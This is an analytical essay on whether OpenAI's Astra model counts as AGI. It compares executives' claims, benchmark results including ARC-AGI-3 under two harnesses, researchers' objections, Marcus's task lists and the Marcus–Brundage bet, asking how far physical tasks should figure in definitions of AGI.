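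Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang named Astra as the model that had achieved it. Huang also mentioned the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train it. The Next Web points out that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe had built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Both men had done business with OpenAI, which is a good reason to ask what they meant, though it doesn't make them wrong.

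AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both had been more specific earlier in the year. Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, in response to the podcaster Lex Fridman's test of whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company. Kahn (2026) describes the dispute that followed in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* Like the definitions based on profits, Fridman's test specifies no tasks, and an AI could pass it by building a software company that owns no robots.

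Brockman had said he expected AGI within a couple of years that could do almost any "intellectual task of how you use your computer", according to podcast notes in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. This covers only work at a computer, the narrowest of the four scopes. If he meant the same scope in September, he was claiming much less than the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter.

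Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI originally expected a moment when everyone would agree it had arrived. He cared most about whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs, which does not require a body.

In the same Stratechery interview, Brockman recalled that in November 2015, before OpenAI had properly started, its founders already imagined an AI that would look at a screen, use a keyboard and mouse, and help with any sort of task. A few months later he co-wrote the plan that included a household robot. OpenAI therefore had a computer-only version of its goal alongside the robot from the beginning, so Brockman's narrow focus on computers in 2026 is weak evidence that trouble with robots changed his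 mind.

### How the scope changes the verdict on Astra

Astra's launch demonstrations were all cognitive tasks, although several concerned physical things. Axios reports that the model formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game and booked a tennis court. OpenAI says Astra can also lay out a printed circuit board and make an animated car transmission. A cognitive-only definition of AGI covers designing a transmission but not assembling one.

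OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the lead in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but not in robotics. Astra can control robot arms to some extent, but in RoboCurve's evaluation it usually failed at the harder of two tasks. Astra isn't close to AGI if AGI has to do every human task.

Astra probably doesn't meet the Charter's definition either. Even if it could do all the knowledge work that people can do from home, that work would be far less than half of the economy by Karpathy's guess.

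The claim is more arguable for computer work, but the evidence is mixed even there. AGI Society lists these results, all of which OpenAI reported itself:

- 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems;
- 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs;
- 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam;
- 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands;
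- 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

Astra's abilities are uneven. It solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems but fails more than a quarter of the tasks in a test of using a computer. These percentages don't show how far it is from human level, because a skilled person might not score 100 per cent either. Limiting an AGI claim to computer work therefore changes it from plainly false to open to reasonable dispute.

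### ARC-AGI-3

The result that received the most attention was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small abstract games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores, one for each harness, the software that connects the model to the games. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that they still fit.

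| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7 per cent without the adapter and 99.9 per cent with it, come from different effort settings, but the gap at any one setting is still between 35.9 and 80.5 points. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from what the model can carry forward from its earlier work. Live Science reports criticism that other developers have no access to the adapter. This is a good objection to comparing Astra with its rivals on the 99.9 per cent score, but a weaker objection to using the score to measure what Astra can do, since people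 also use their memories when they play. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize calculated the median from players who completed the level, in a test of about 500 members of the public.

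ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". On a plain reading, "any skill" includes pouring coffee. But the games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark are turn-based, so nothing changes while the model chooses an action, and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. When a robot pours coffee, the cup keeps filling while the robot chooses its next action, and a grasp that held the cup once may let it slip the next time. ARC-AGI-3 does test the ability to work out how unfamiliar things behave from a few attempts, which a robot would need in a strange kitchen, but not whether the robot could then move well enough to use what it had learned.

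When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this for Astra, writing that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" and that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, told ACS that the benchmark measures one specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is meant to be general.

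### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which is linked to the annual research conference on AGI, compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The tests can be sorted by whether a system without a body could pass them:

| Does the test need a body? | Tests in the comparison |
|---|---|
| No | Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't account for; the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test; Atari video games; ARC-AGI; GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants; METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete; DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"; the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks |
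| Partly, or depending on the version | IQ-style tests; the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which the tests use whatever is in a room that may be real or simulated; Nilsson's employment test |
| Yes | The coffee test; the robot student test; the Robot Scientist, which does laboratory experiments; Open X-Embodiment, a robotics project; driverless cars |

Researchers have proposed many cognitive tests and many physical ones for AGI, so the field never agreed to exclude physical tasks. The direct evidence about Astra is much more heavily cognitive, coming from ARC-AGI-3 and from tests of reasoning, computer use and professional work. AGI Society acknowledges that other proposed dimensions "have not been directly evaluated" on the model.

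Even some tests that don't require a body lack direct results for Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models. Researchers tested one of these models, GPT-4.5, on a five-minute version of the imitation game in 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* presents the result as a challenge to the old belief that passing was almost impossible. Astra would probably do at least as well as GPT-4.5, but that is an inference, not a test result.

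The closest evidence on the tests that need a body comes from robots that use Astra or similar models. Reliably putting a block in a bowl is much easier than making coffee in a stranger's house. Other machines do better on some of the rows. Waymo, for example, has published comparisons of crash rates between its driverless cars and human drivers.

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society argues that what several AI systems can do between them is not necessarily what Astra can do. The same reasoning rules out making the case for AGI by combining Waymo's cars with a humanoid that folds towels and a language model that drafts contracts. Hernández-Orallo called a similar trick the "big switch".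 Allowing such a collection would make a definition that includes physical tasks easier to satisfy, but the definition would no longer measure generality in one system.

### Objections that have nothing to do with bodies

Many people who rejected the claims about Astra did not mention robots. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, says that Astra only does things he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He proposed the robot student test in 2012, but this objection would apply equally to a system with a body. His first point is also a poor argument against AGI in the ordinary sense, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do, but faster, would easily qualify.

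Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. He expects such a system to be more compact than a person and to have read less, yet to learn and reason better. This standard concerns how a system acquires its abilities, so adding or removing physical tasks would not change whether a system meets it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived years before Astra. He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that language models already qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. In his view, the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. He adds that people who say "AGI" now often mean superintelligence.

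Agüera y Arcas also thinks that language makes ever broader abilities possible, partly because a language model can call on other software where it is weak. In principle, that software could include a robot's policy, but this would give the model physical skill only if the policy were good enough. In RoboColosseum's tests without task-specific training, most attempts failed.

### Marcus's two lists

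Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus has published two lists of tasks for judging AGI, several years apart, and only the first includes a physical task.

He wrote the first in 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet against it. The Next Web (2022) reports that he then predicted five things AI would still be unable to do in 2029, arranged from the easiest for most people to those that need the most expertise:

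1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
5. turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

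Wadhwa worded the last two in *Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI*, an article he wrote with Marcus. They present the cooking task as a nod to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, but it is much harder, because a cook has to chop, stir, judge when food is done and manage several dishes at once. A Physical Intelligence robot has cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, which is still far from cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen.

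A reader of Marcus objected at the time that an AGI might fail the third task simply because nobody had yet built a sufficiently dextrous robot. The objection is fair if the robot lacks a good enough hand, but much weaker if a person could cook by operating the same robot, since the failure would then lie in how the system controls it.

The second list comes from Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks drawn from two of Marcus's earlier essays. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

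Marcus included a physical task in one list and agreed to leave it out of the next, which is close to the pattern in Mitchell's account. But unlike a definition, a bet has a deadline and judges, so the two sides have reasons to choose tasks that make for a fair contest, whether or not those tasks cover everything AGI should do. Marcus also wanted the second list to be demanding in other ways. Three of its tasks require work good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, and one reader of Marcus and Brundage said these were "verging on 'super' intelligence".

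Forrester makes the same complaint. It points out that Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which asks for the abilities of a well-educated adult, but then judged Astra by a list that sets a much higher standard. Neither standard requires cooking, so this dispute is about how good AGI has to be, not which kinds of task count. The second list covers fewer kinds of task than the first but sets a higher standard. Removing the physical tasks did not make the test easier overall, because millions of people can cook a decent meal in someone else's kitchen and almost none will make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

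Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Brundage needs eight to win the bet, so Astra would be at least six short. Marcus has an interest in a low count, and his estimate is not a ruling by the bet's judges.

The count also depends on whether one system has to do every task. The bet uses the plural "AI systems", so on a plain reading different systems could do different tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* records an earlier forecast by Marcus that no "single system" would solve more than four of the ten by the end of 2025. Astra alone could therefore fall well short while several systems together came closer to winning the bet for Brundage.

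### What the forecasts measure

Forecasts of AGI, like claims that it has arrived, are hard to compare when people define AGI differently. Musk gave a date of 2029 and Brockman one within a couple of years, but Brockman was describing intellectual work on a computer. The two dates can be compared only if Musk meant the same thing. Forecasts of particular tasks are easier to interpret because both sides know what would have to happen.

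Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a page on a website where people forecast future events, also shows forecasts for some of Marcus's 2022 tasks. These were the estimates in January 2025, about twenty months before Astra:

| Event | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| AI can read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030 | 99% |
| AI can turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a checkable form before 2030 | 90% |
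| AI achieves more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030 | 96% |
| Brundage wins the bet on ten tasks by the end of 2027 | 17% |

AI could pass the AGI test behind the 96 per cent forecast without being able to cook, even though cooking is one of the test's five tasks. Passing takes "more than two" tasks, meaning at least three, and four of the five need no body. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this forecast, or from the two above it, about when a robot will be able to cook.

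The same forecasters who were nearly certain about the novel gave Brundage only a 17 per cent chance of winning a bet with no physical tasks. The bet has an earlier deadline, requires eight successes instead of three, and includes the prize-worthy books and discoveries. Leaving out physical tasks does not by itself make a forecast optimistic, so when one version of AGI is forecast to arrive later than another, the gap can't simply be read as the extra time robots will need.

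The terms of the bet imply a very different view from the forecasters'. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one of his. Judged only by the money, Brundage breaks even when his chance of winning, p, satisfies

2,000 · p = 20,000 · (1 − p),

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91 per cent. At the forecasters' 17 per cent, his expected donation would be $16,600 and Marcus's $340. Only 54 people had made a forecast, and people sometimes accept poor odds to draw attention to a prediction, so neither number is a precise measure of what experts believed. Marcus and Brundage do say that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence. The difference between 17 and 91 per cent is a disagreement about cognitive tasks alone, and better robots would do nothing to settle it.
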